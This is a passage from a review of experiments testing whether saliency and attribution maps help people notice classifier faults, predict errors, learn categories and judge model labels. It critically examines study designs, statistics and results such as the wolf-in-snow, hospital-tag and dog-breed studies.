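
Participants in the experiment by Colin and colleagues only had to predict a classifier's answers. A developer checking a classifier before release has a harder job, because she has to notice that something is wrong, often without knowing what to look for.

### Noticing the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built their faulty wolf classifier to test whether people could find a model's faults. In *Why Should I Trust You?* they showed ten photographs and the classifier's outputs to 27 graduate students, who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The classifier was right about eight of the photographs, but it mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

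The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing the same photographs with explanations from LIME, which divides a photograph into patches and shows the ones that contributed most to the output. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

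Twelve students named the snow before seeing the explanations and 25 named it afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

The change in what students noticed is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the least favourable case, the two students who missed the snow at the end had both named it at the start. Then 15 students started naming it and two stopped, which still gives p ≈ 0.002. The fall in trust is less certain, because the published totals don't show how many students changed their minds in each direction. In the least favourable case, p is about 0.09.

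It's harder to say how much of the change came from the explanations because, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, no group went through both rounds without them. The fault was also fairly easy to find, since 12 students found it without help. The ten photographs included both exceptions that reveal the fault, whereas in practice a developer would have to come across such exceptions herself.

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a program that chooses a few examples to show a person, so that their explanations together cover as many of the important features as possible. They tested it on two classifiers that sort texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One was more accurate on the usual test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new websites (57.3% against 69.0%), because it relied on things like authors' names. People recruited on Mechanical Turk picked the classifier that did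 better on new websites more often when the program chose the examples than when it drew them at random. Ribeiro and colleagues left the question of how to choose images to future work.

### Picture or caption?

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, asked people a simpler question about which part of an image a network uses. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs that had a caption at the bottom. For one network, the caption always named the right object, while for the others a random word replaced it in some or all of the photographs. Kim and colleagues then tested the networks on photographs without captions, since a network that stayed accurate must have relied on the picture.

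Fifty Mechanical Turk workers saw maps from either the network with perfectly reliable captions or the one with random captions. Each worker did six tasks, one for each of the three classes with each method, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

The workers identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They made 300 judgments in total, so the standard error is about 3 percentage points and the true rate is unlikely to be above 58%. The experiment had no group without maps, but accuracy was so close to guessing that the maps could not have helped much.

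Some maps were also misleading, which the average does not show. Both networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, but workers who saw maps from the network with reliable captions thought the caption mattered more. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two methods led people to the correct answer, the other did not, so a developer who tried both would have had to guess which to believe.

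This result is surprising because the caption and the object are in different parts of the photograph, so location should have been enough. The workers didn't need to know what the network had detected in either part.

### Deciding whether to sell a classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied a decision closer to the one a developer makes. They recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The classifiers sorted dogs into ten breeds.

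Participants saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the classifier's outputs and maps from plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated whether the classifier was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The table shows their ratings for a sound classifier and four faulty cases.

| Case | What the experimenters did | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
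|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Trained the classifier normally | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background | Gave each breed its own background, such as a canyon for beagles | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Random labels | Trained the classifier on randomised labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reset layer | Replaced the weights of the last layer with random ones | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Unknown breeds | Showed a sound classifier breeds it had not learned | rejected | rejected | rejected |

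The numbers are median ratings. Two of the medians for random labels look wrong. The appendix gives SmoothGrad a mean of 1.31, but with a median of 2, at least half of the ratings were 2 or higher, so the mean must be at least 1.5. The paper may have swapped the medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which had a mean of 1.94. Either way, participants clearly rejected the classifier.

For the last three faults, participants mostly gave the wrong labels as their reason and rarely mentioned the maps. This was sensible, because anyone who can tell a pug from a beagle sees at once that such a classifier is broken, and participants had read a short guide to the breeds. A classifier that assigns ten breeds at random gets all four photographs right about once in 10,000 times, and one shown an unknown breed has to answer with one of the ten it knows. A map takes effort to interpret and could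 only have confirmed the fault. A lay person can't tell whether the label on an X-ray is wrong, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the labels in a task where they have no expertise.

Only the background fault really tests the maps. The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the classifier's labels were probably right and did not reveal the fault. Participants were unsure about this classifier, and some would have sold it.

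However, the mean ratings differed greatly between the methods. With SmoothGrad, the sound classifier averaged 3.77 and the one with the background fault 1.98. With plain gradient, the averages were 3.88 and 2.35. With Integrated Gradients, they were 2.81 and 3.05, so people rated the faulty classifier slightly higher. If people had judged by the labels alone, the choice of method would have made no difference. SmoothGrad and plain gradient apparently helped people recognise the fault, although the experiment had no group without maps to confirm this. The odd backgrounds may also have made people suspicious, but they were present with all three methods.

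A training set is more likely to have a small share of wrong labels than random labels throughout. Adebayo and colleagues tested this more common problem only by computation. They trained a network to separate birds from dogs with 10% of the labels flipped. For a mislabelled training image, they compared the map from this network with the map from a network that had learned the right label. The maps scored between 0.73 and 0.99 on the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. A developer looking for mislabelled images would therefore get little help from the maps. Some methods also fail to reveal a reset layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, for instance, hardly change when random weights replace those in a network's upper layers.

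### Faults that nobody has mentioned

Suppose an engineer receives a classifier that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, where they asked whether explanations would help her find out.

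They planted three such cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a tag with a hospital's initials, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. To check whether a classifier relied on a cue, they added it to images that the classifier assigned to other classes, and counted how many switched to the class that went with the cue. They called a classifier faulty if more than 85% switched, and sound if, for every cue, fewer than 10% did.

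In the experiment with people, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The experimenters warned one of two groups that the classifier might rely on irrelevant cues. Participants saw either one of three kinds of explanation, including SmoothGrad maps, or only the classifier's outputs.

One of the other explanations ranked the training images by their influence on an output. The remaining one was TCAV, the concept-based method that Kim and colleagues had introduced. To test for a hospital tag with TCAV, a user collects images with tags and some random images without them. A program finds the direction *v* that separates the network's activations for the two sets. The score is

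$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images } x \text{ in the class with } \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v > 0}{\text{number of images in the class}}$$

where *f*(*x*) stands for the activations and *h* for the class score computed from them. If a small step towards "tag" raises the class score for 90 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.9. A user gets this number only for concepts that she has thought of testing.

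The table gives the median ratings, on the same scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, with warning | Faulty, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people who were not warned did not clearly reject the faulty classifier, whichever explanation they saw. Among people who were warned, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected it.

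This summary is fair if the standard is whether people would stop a release, since a rating of 3 is not a decision to stop one. But people who saw SmoothGrad maps without a warning gave the faulty classifier a median rating one point below the sound one, while people who saw only the outputs rated both the same. The two groups' ratings of the faulty classifier differed significantly. So the maps seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to act on it. Medians on a five-point scale are also crude, and only the full distribution would show whether a few participants had found the fault or many had vague misgivings.

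The warning did little for people with SmoothGrad maps, whose median ratings stayed the same. It probably made TCAV more useful because each TCAV score comes with the name of a cue. Someone who knows that hospital tags can be a problem only has to check for a high score for "tag", while someone with a heatmap still has to interpret the picture.

A map also can't highlight a tag in an image that doesn't have one, so if the engineer inspects only untagged X-rays, she may see nothing unusual however good the method is. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible cue to make maps of images that contain it, for the class associated with that cue. This is good advice for confirming a suspicion, but the engineer can follow it only if she already has one.

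### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested whether a map helps people understand a classifier's mistakes, using images that an ImageNet classifier had labelled incorrectly. They showed Mechanical Turk workers an image and its correct label, told them that an algorithm had mistaken it for something else, and asked them to pick the algorithm's label from five options. The other four were random labels from ImageNet's thousand classes.

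Workers in the explanation group saw five pictures alongside the image: a Grad-CAM map, a SmoothGrad map, and three copies of the image with all but the most important 20%, 40% or 50% blacked out.

In the first experiment, people with maps were right 73% of the time and people without maps 81%. Shen and Huang used 100 images for each condition and collected nine answers per image. The two conditions used different images, and people without maps happened to get more in which the classifier had confused two similar things, the easiest errors to guess. If their images had had the same mix of errors as the other group's, their accuracy would have been about 79%, so the mix explains roughly two points of the eight-point gap.

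The second experiment removed this problem by using the same 200 new images in both conditions. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without. Different workers took part in each condition, so a few careless people in the group with maps could have lowered its average. But most workers in the first experiment had answered in both conditions, and maps appeared to lower accuracy there too. Neither experiment has the other's main weakness, so together they make a good case that these explanations lowered accuracy in this task. In all, 150 workers took part.

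Without maps, a worker can pick the option that looks most like the photograph, which works very well when the four alternatives are random. The maps may have made people worse by drawing them away from this strategy and towards details that the options didn't help them interpret. Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may be too inaccurate, that heatmaps may convey too little, or that the methods may work poorly on images the classifier gets wrong. The five extra pictures may also have simply distracted workers, who earned five cents per image. The experiment had no group that saw five control maps, which would have shown whether this was the reason.

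The workers also had to explain each error from a single image, so they had no chance to learn how the classifier behaves. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) gave people more to learn from. Their classifier could report several of 20 kinds of object in one photograph, and 64 participants predicted whether it would recognise the cat or the horse in 14 new photographs.

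For each new photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples from the training set: six in which the classifier had found the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had reported an animal that wasn't there. Half of the participants saw the examples with maps made by layerwise relevance propagation, which distributes the network's output backwards through its layers. As in the later experiment by Colin and colleagues, the new photographs had no maps. Participants earned £8 plus 50p for each correct prediction.

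People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without maps 55.1% (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct prediction in 14. The ratio of the two accuracies is 1.10, the same as the Utility of Grad-CAM on the leaves. The p-value is only just below the usual threshold, so the true benefit could be close to zero. Even with maps, people did only about ten points better than chance.

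Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked participants to list two or three features that the classifier responds to and two or three that it ignores. The maps helped participants notice some of the specific features highlighted. It makes sense that this helped so little with the predictions, because a participant may learn that the classifier responds to a horse's legs and still not know how much the legs count compared with everything else, and so whether it will recognise a horse whose legs are half hidden. The researchers also worry that maps might draw attention away from properties that heatmaps don't usually highlight, but they couldn't tell from their data whether this had happened.

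### Faults outside the object and confusions within it

A map should reveal a fault like reliance on snow more easily than a confusion between two foxes, because people expect an animal classifier to respond to the animal. They can see at a glance that something is off when the map is bright on the ground, but a map that is bright on the animal's head looks right even if the classifier has learned the wrong feature.

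The reasons people gave in the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues support this account. When the classifier relied on backgrounds, most participants said that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. For the normal classifier, 30% of those shown plain gradient maps and 40% of those shown SmoothGrad maps said that the map had highlighted what they expected. The students' discovery of the snow in the wolf photographs also supports this account, as does the contrast that Colin and colleagues found between huskies and foxes.

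The captions don't fit. They were outside the object and easy to see, but people with maps did no better than chance. The hospital tags suggest a reason. Adebayo and colleagues compared SmoothGrad's maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. They did this for faulty and sound classifiers, again using the structural similarity index:

| Images | Classifier relies on the tag | Classifier ignores the tag |
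|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 |

For the knees and the dogs, the map resembles the ideal almost as closely when the classifier ignores the tag as when it uses it. A bright tag would therefore give an engineer little reason to conclude that the classifier uses it. Gradient methods may respond to the sharp edges and strong contrast of printed letters whether or not the classifier uses the letters. If the captions had the same effect, people would have seen them highlighted in the maps of both networks. Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the mistake workers made with the cabs.

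A cue outside the object can also be hard to recognise. When the cue was a blurred background, SmoothGrad's maps scored only 0.18 to 0.30 for similarity to the ideal map. These figures need checking, because another table in the appendix gives 0.84 for the blurred hand X-rays and doesn't explain the difference. Even a perfect map would only highlight the background, and the viewer would still have to work out that its sharpness matters rather than, say, the grass.

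Shen and Huang sorted the classifier's errors by their apparent cause, which allows another test. The table gives accuracy with and without maps; significant differences are in bold.

| Apparent cause of the error | Experiment 1, with / without | Experiment 2, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier used only part of the object | 77% / 76% | 57% / 52% |
| Classifier chose another object in the image | 83% / 77% | 74% / 71% |
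| Two classes look similar | **71% / 87%** | **66% / 84%** |
| Classifier relied on the background or scene | **54% / 75%** | **41% / 59%** |
| The "correct" label was doubtful | 71% / 78% | 67% / 77% |

The harm from maps when two classes look similar is consistent with the account. But maps did just as much harm when the classifier relied on the background, where they should have helped. This evidence comes from fewer than 20 images per condition in each experiment. Shen and Huang also inferred the causes of the errors by looking at the images, so some errors they attributed to the background may have had other causes.

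The task probably matters more. One of their examples is a bathroom that the classifier labelled "shower curtain" although there was no curtain. A worker who sees the whole bathroom can easily guess this label from the list, but the guess is harder if a mask hides everything except a few tiles. A developer checking whether the classifier relies on the background might still learn something useful from those tiles.

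When the classifier had labelled another object in the image, people with maps scored only six points higher in one experiment and three in the other, and neither difference was significant. Maps ought to help most on these images, since a good map would point to the labelled object and nearly give away the answer.

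## Recognising and learning categories from highlighted regions

Shen and Huang gave workers masked copies of a photograph as extra help. Other experimenters show people only the masked copy and ask what is in the photograph. A program ranks the pixels by importance in an attribution map, keeps the top 5%, for example, and blacks out the rest. If people can still name the object quickly and correctly, the map highlights evidence that they recognise. Every method keeps the same share of the picture, so none can do better just by showing more of it. The mask can also hide the top-ranked pixels instead, in which case a good map makes the object hard to name.

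This is an image-focused task, and a map can fail it for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. For the wolf classifier that detects snow, a faithful map would fail because it would leave only snow visible, while a map that wrongly highlighted the wolf's face would do very well.

### Facial expressions

Biessmann and Refiano used this design in their experiment with angry and happy faces, which revealed more of each face in steps. They chose faces because a map of an everyday photograph can succeed just by locating the object, but recognising an expression requires a pattern of features.

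When 6% of the pixels were visible, participants named an emotion in 663 of 1,860 responses and chose "I don't know" in the rest. With between 6% and 15% visible, almost twice as many people named an emotion with guided backpropagation as with plain gradient. Accuracy was also highest with guided backpropagation, followed by layerwise relevance propagation and then plain gradient. The gap was widest when around 15% of the face was visible and disappeared above 45%. Accuracy started at about 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two emotions, presumably because "I don't know" counted as an error.

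Each series ran from few pixels to many. Response times were short at first, rose slightly at around 15% of the pixels, and then fell. People answered quickly at the start because they could see they had no chance of recognising the expression, and quickly at the end because most had already recognised it and kept pressing the same button. A fast answer late in the series is therefore poor evidence that the map was easy to read.

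The model behind the maps was EmoPy, an open-source program for recognising emotions. Its published results imply that it classified about 59% of the 114 angry and happy faces correctly, while always answering "happiness" would have been right for 61%. Participants could therefore read expressions from pixels chosen to explain a model that could barely tell the two expressions apart. Surprisingly, guided backpropagation came first, although its maps depend little on a network's upper layers. If the method mainly preserves the outlines of a face, that would explain its success here but would be a poor reason to use the method for studying the model.

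Biessmann and Refiano also examined the faces the model had misclassified. When 6% to 19% of the pixels were visible, people gave the same wrong answer as the model more often with guided backpropagation than with the other methods. Biessmann and Refiano call this a trend, but conclude from it that more intuitive explanations also lead people to repeat a model's errors.

"Replicate" may be too strong. The screen, as described, contained only the masked face and the answer buttons, so participants apparently never saw the model's answer. Because there were only two emotions, anyone who named the wrong one when the model was wrong automatically agreed with it. Guided backpropagation made people more willing to name an emotion at all, which could increase wrong answers as well as right ones. A better measure would be the share of wrong answers among the responses that named an emotion. If that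 share also rose, the visible pixels were probably misleading people the same way they misled the model.

### Single objects and whole scenes

*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* tested whether the best method depends on what defines a class. The researchers used 60 photographs in three pairs of classes. A single object defines lighthouses and windmills, the combination of objects defines offices and dining rooms, and the overall look of the landscape defines deserts and wheat fields.

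The network was a ResNet with 152 layers, trained on photographs of places. The researchers compared masks made with Grad-CAM and with XRAI, which divides a photograph into regions and scores each one using Integrated Gradients. They also made two kinds of mask without the network, one showing the areas that people had looked at while classifying the photographs and the other showing the areas that people had outlined as most relevant. Every mask left 5% of the photograph visible.

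In each trial, a word such as "desert" appeared for one second, followed by a masked photograph. Participants pressed one key if the two matched and another if they didn't. In the first experiment, a wrong word could come from any of the other five classes, so people could often answer by elimination. A dark square might be unrecognisable as a computer monitor, but it is clearly not part of a desert. A second experiment, with 24 new participants, prevented this by always taking the wrong word from the same pair. Its error rates and average response times were as follows:

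| Source of the visible region | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0%, 900 ms | 6.2%, 1,026 ms | 12.9%, 1,014 ms |
| Outlines drawn by people | 4.2%, 828 ms | 9.0%, 995 ms | 10.4%, 947 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0%, 1,059 ms | 6.0%, 976 ms | 15.0%, 1,002 ms |
| XRAI | 7.5%, 947 ms | 16.2%, 1,292 ms | 19.4%, 1,088 ms |

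Participants made twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI on lighthouses and windmills, but nearly three times as many with XRAI as with Grad-CAM on offices and dining rooms. These differences are almost invisible in the overall error rates of 12.0% for Grad-CAM and 14.4% for XRAI. For landscapes, Grad-CAM was significantly better in the first experiment (11.3% errors against 17.9%) but not in the second.

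The regions left visible may explain this. Grad-CAM often kept the bottom of a lighthouse and hid the top, which is easier to recognise. In dining rooms, it tended to keep the dishes on the table. XRAI tended to keep areas with clear edges, such as chair seats, table legs and windows, which could belong to almost any room.

After the main task, 32 participants rated how well each region depicted its class, from 1 to 10. XRAI scored 8.6 for objects and 4.5 for indoor scenes, while Grad-CAM scored 6.7 and 7.2. In this experiment, people's ratings agreed with their performance.

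The pattern may not extend to other objects and rooms, because each type of image had only two classes and 20 photographs. For lighthouses and windmills, any disadvantage of XRAI compared with the regions chosen by people came from just two photographs.

The two kinds of region chosen by people led to the fewest errors overall, just under 8% each. These regions came from people looking at photographs and contain no information about the network, so a region can be excellent evidence of what a photograph shows without being evidence about a model. The researchers point out that their experiments can't show whether attribution maps are useful, because they had no condition without them. In that condition, people would have seen the whole photograph, which is easier to classify than any 5% of it.

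According to the same paper, Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that people could name a scene from fewer pieces when a network had ranked the pieces than when other people had. The human rankers, who sorted 50 pieces of each scene by hand, put the main object first and left out the surroundings that help a viewer recognise a scene.

### Which object is highlighted?

In a newer experiment, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) left the whole photograph visible and asked people which object a heatmap highlighted. Their paper, *Disentangling Hallucinations*, studies vision-language models such as CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text. A user can make a heatmap for any word, even one for something that isn't in the picture. On a photograph of a horse and a dog, the heatmap for "sheep" may still highlight the animals.

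CLIP represents each text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and related words have vectors that point in similar directions. If a map depends linearly on the text vector, the map for "sheep" on a photograph of a dog splits into two parts:

$$V_{\text{sheep}} = \cos\theta \; V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\text{rest}}$$

Here θ is the angle between the two text vectors, and *V*_rest comes from the part of "sheep" that has nothing in common with "dog". The first term is a fainter copy of the dog's map, but it can still be quite strong because cos θ averages 0.59 across all pairs of ImageNet class names. Bilgiç and colleagues remove the shared part from the text vector before making the map. The linear formula is only approximate for some of the methods they tested.

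They recruited 200 people and used 50 photographs, each with at least two different objects. For each photograph, they used five attribution methods, with and without the correction, to make heatmaps for two objects in it and one that was absent. Participants did not know which word had produced a heatmap. They chose between the two visible objects and "none of them", and rated their confidence. After seeing the correct answer, they also rated how well the heatmap worked.

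The correction significantly increased accuracy (F = 149.8, p < 0.001) and both ratings. The degrees of freedom suggest that 196 people each contributed ten scores, one for each method with and without the correction. If so, the correction raised accuracy by about half a standard deviation, and the choice of method accounted for roughly twice as much of the variation as the correction.

The test favoured the correction in one respect. To make the maps, Bilgiç and colleagues gave it a short list of words to separate from one another, which named the two objects in the photograph and the absent one. A user who doesn't know what the model might be confusing would have to supply a longer, less exact list. They found that general lists also improved computed scores, but they didn't test the resulting maps on people.

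The task also did not measure whether a map showed what the model had used. Participants had to identify the word that the experimenters had entered, so a perfect outline of the dog would have scored full marks for "dog" even if the model had used only part of the dog. If CLIP's score for "sheep" rises because there is a dog in the picture, a "sheep" map that highlights the dog is faithful. The corrected map is better for locating a sheep, but an engineer who wants to know why CLIP gave "sheep" a high score may need the uncorrected one.

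### Teaching people to tell species apart

In category teaching, people study examples with heatmaps and then classify new images without them. A student guesses the species in a photograph, then sees the correct name and a heatmap of the relevant area. Viceroy and queen butterflies, for instance, are both orange, but a viceroy has a dark band across its wings and a queen has white spots. With only the name as feedback, the student has to find these markings without help.

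Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, produced such feedback with class activation mapping, a close relative of Grad-CAM. Having an expert mark the areas by hand takes time, whereas a network needs only labelled photographs. The researchers made each map for the correct species, even if the network would have predicted a different one.

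Their program also chooses which photographs to show. It treats a learner as somebody who holds one rule at a time, such as "the darker butterfly is the queen", and switches to another when a label contradicts it. The program assumes that learners reject a contradicted rule more firmly if the map is easy to read, so it prefers photographs with such maps. It estimates the difficulty of a map from its brightness values *e*, which run from 0 to 1 over *J* pixels:

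$$\text{difficulty} = -\frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} e_j \log e_j$$

A map's difficulty is zero if every pixel is either fully bright or fully dark, and intermediate values raise it. The program was also designed to favour typical photographs, because an earlier teaching program tended to select odd ones.

Mac Aodha and colleagues report that, on average, people taught this way did better on test images in difficult categorisation tasks than people taught with existing methods. The program differs from earlier ones in both its maps and its choice of photographs, so the advantage can't be attributed to the maps alone. Under their measure of difficulty, a map that covers an entire butterfly in solid colour counts as very easy to read, even though it doesn't point the student to the band or the spots.

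According to Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, Grad-CAM often produces nearly the same map for similar species. On close-up photographs of birds, it tends to highlight most of the bird, whichever of the likely species it is explaining. A student who asks why a bird is a cardinal and not a summer tanager learns very little from these maps.

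Wang and Vasconcelos combine the map for "cardinal", the map for "summer tanager" and a map of the network's confidence. The combined map highlights the areas that count strongly towards one species and weakly towards the other. They make a second map for the other species, so the student can compare matching parts of the two birds. The cardinal and the tanager differ mainly in the head.

They report that these maps improved students' performance in teaching experiments. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* had tested its contrastive maps only with computed scores, so this is useful evidence that people can learn from a map of the difference between two classes. It makes the failure of ordinary heatmaps on the kit foxes and red foxes seem less conclusive. However, learning the names of the birds was an easier task than the one in the fox experiment, where participants had to predict a classifier's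 answers, half of which were wrong.

A student can pass a species test without knowing how the classifier behaves, just as participants in the 2022 experiment may have predicted the leaf classifier's outputs by learning to tell the leaves apart. A good score also doesn't prove that the student can recognise the species. Students who studied maps from the snow-detecting wolf classifier would probably learn to look for snow, so they could pass a test on photographs with the same backgrounds but fail one that showed wolves on grass.

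## Deciding about an image with a model's advice

A doctor who reads a scan with a model's help sees the model's answer before giving her own. If she also sees an attribution map, she can use it to help decide whether to accept that answer. Measuring what the map adds requires four accuracy figures: the person alone, the model alone, the person with the model's output, and the person with both the output and a map.

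If people who see a model's output and an attribution map do better than people working alone, the output may explain the whole improvement. The map's effect is the difference between their results and those of people who see only the output. The model's own accuracy also matters because a person who simply copies a good model will do well.

Agreement with the model is a poor substitute for these figures. Suppose a model labels 100 photographs, 80 of them correctly, and a person has to accept or reject each label:

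| | Output alone | Output and map |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct labels | 60 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Accepts wrong labels | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Agrees with the model | 68 | 76 |
| Decides correctly | 60 + 12 = 72 | 64 + 8 = 72 |

With the map, the person accepts four more correct labels and four more wrong ones. Agreement rises by eight points and accuracy doesn't change.

The result also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the person keeps the same habits, the map raises accuracy from about 74% to 78% when the model is right 95% of the time, but lowers it from about 68% to 60% when the model is right half the time. So a map that makes people worse at telling right labels from wrong ones can still look helpful if the model is rarely wrong. This matters for experiments that deliberately include many errors, as the 2022 one did.

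### Accepting or rejecting a label

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed participants a photograph, a ResNet-34 network's label for it and the network's confidence in that label. Participants answered yes or no to whether the label was correct. One experiment used ImageNet's thousand classes and the other used 120 dog breeds.

In each experiment, one group saw only the label and confidence. A second group also saw an attribution map made with Grad-CAM, and a third saw one made with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score. A fourth group saw a control map from a separate network that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class that the ResNet-34 represents as most similar to the photograph.

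After screening, 161 lay people remained in the ImageNet experiment and 159 in the dog experiment, with at least 30 in each group. Each person judged 30 photographs, plus ten easy ones as an attention check. Before each photograph, all groups saw a short definition of the label and three random training images of that class, so even people who were shown no explanation had some idea of what a lorikeet, for example, looks like.

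Each experiment drew on 450 photographs. The network had classified 150 correctly and 150 wrongly. The other 150 were adversarial images, which are photographs with tiny, hard-to-see changes that make a network misclassify them. The table gives the average accuracy over all three kinds.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
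| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Control map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest training images did significantly better than Grad-CAM and the control map, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". The nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, which gave people a reason to reject the label that a heatmap on the bird would not have given them.

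On the dog images, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the nearest training images than with confidence alone. They scored one point lower with Grad-CAM, but that difference was not significant, so only one of the two attribution methods significantly reduced accuracy. All five groups did worse than a person who rejected every label, who would have been right about 67% of the time because two thirds of the labels were wrong.

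The responses to the ordinary dog photographs, without the adversarial ones, show how the harm came about. Half of these labels were correct.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Accepted correct labels | Accepted wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 75.1% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 60.5% | 58.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 79.0% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Control map | 71.2% | 53.8% | 58.9% |
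| Nearest training images | 79.6% | 67.0% | 56.7% |

The Grad-CAM group agreed with the model slightly more often and was equally accurate, as in the invented example, but so small a change could be due to chance. The evidence of over-reliance is stronger for Extremal Perturbation. People who saw its maps accepted nine percentage points more of the wrong labels and only four points more of the correct ones.

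Nguyen and colleagues think the dog heatmaps failed because they highlighted a broad region of the body rather than a feature that distinguishes the breed. Similar training images can mislead in the same way, because a lay person sees three dogs that look just like the one in the photograph and concludes that the label is right. The results for adversarial dog images fit this explanation. The published averages imply that people caught about 68% of the model's errors on these images when shown only its confidence, 65% with Grad-CAM, and 58% with either Extremal Perturbation or the nearest training images.

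The control map instead made people a little more likely to reject labels, so showing a heatmap doesn't by itself increase agreement. A map that looks wrong can make people more suspicious, which helps when most of the labels are wrong.

### The same people with a more typical set of photographs

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how well people would do if errors were as rare as they are in the original collections. They divided the ordinary photographs into six groups by whether the label was correct and how confident the network was, then weighted each group by its frequency in those collections.

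The baseline for the model alone was a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. This rule was right 80.8% of the time on ImageNet and 81.1% on the dog images. Its threshold was the one that worked best on these same collections, which gives the rule a slight advantage.

On ImageNet, people shown only the model's confidence reached 84.8% accuracy, and people shown a heatmap did about six to eight points better than the rule. The gain also appeared with the control map. Perhaps people benefit just from having the main object pointed out, in which case the gain is little evidence that explaining the network is useful.

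On the dog images, people shown only the model's confidence or any heatmap did worse than the rule, while people shown the nearest training images reached 82.9%. According to the paper, attribution maps made the team do worse than the AI alone. But people without maps also did worse than the rule, which shows that lay people add little to a dog classifier, whatever they are shown.

In the more relevant comparison, between people with and without maps, the weighting changes the result. Correct labels with high confidence make up 71% of the dog photographs, and people accepted 90.3% of them with Grad-CAM and 86.7% without. With the other groups included, Grad-CAM is 2.5 to 4 points ahead of confidence alone. This is the opposite of the overall result, but the estimate is shaky because it rests largely on about 100 answers per method. Müller found a similar pattern in her review, where maps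 in image-focused tasks usually helped only when the model's output was correct.

The experiment tested only two attribution methods. Nguyen and colleagues had dropped plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because their maps looked too noisy to be useful. That was a reasonable way to save money, but plain gradient's noisy maps were among the most useful for the leaves in the 2022 experiment by Colin and colleagues.

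In a smaller experiment with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision, the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0% and the six who used the nearest training images averaged 76.7%. The paper calls the training images significantly more useful, but a standard test on the published averages and spreads gives p ≈ 0.09, so the result is only suggestive. No expert worked with the model's confidence alone, so the experiment can't show whether Grad-CAM helped or harmed them.

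### Belief in a prediction and the ability to check it

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) separates two things that the yes-or-no question combines. In its agreement task, a participant sees a photograph and one prediction with its explanation, then says how confident she is that the prediction is correct. This measures how much people believe a prediction when they see its explanation.

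In the distinction task, a participant sees four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and has to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM, this means comparing four heatmaps of the same bird, one for each candidate species. A participant who finds every explanation convincing can't succeed by accepting them all, because she has to choose one.

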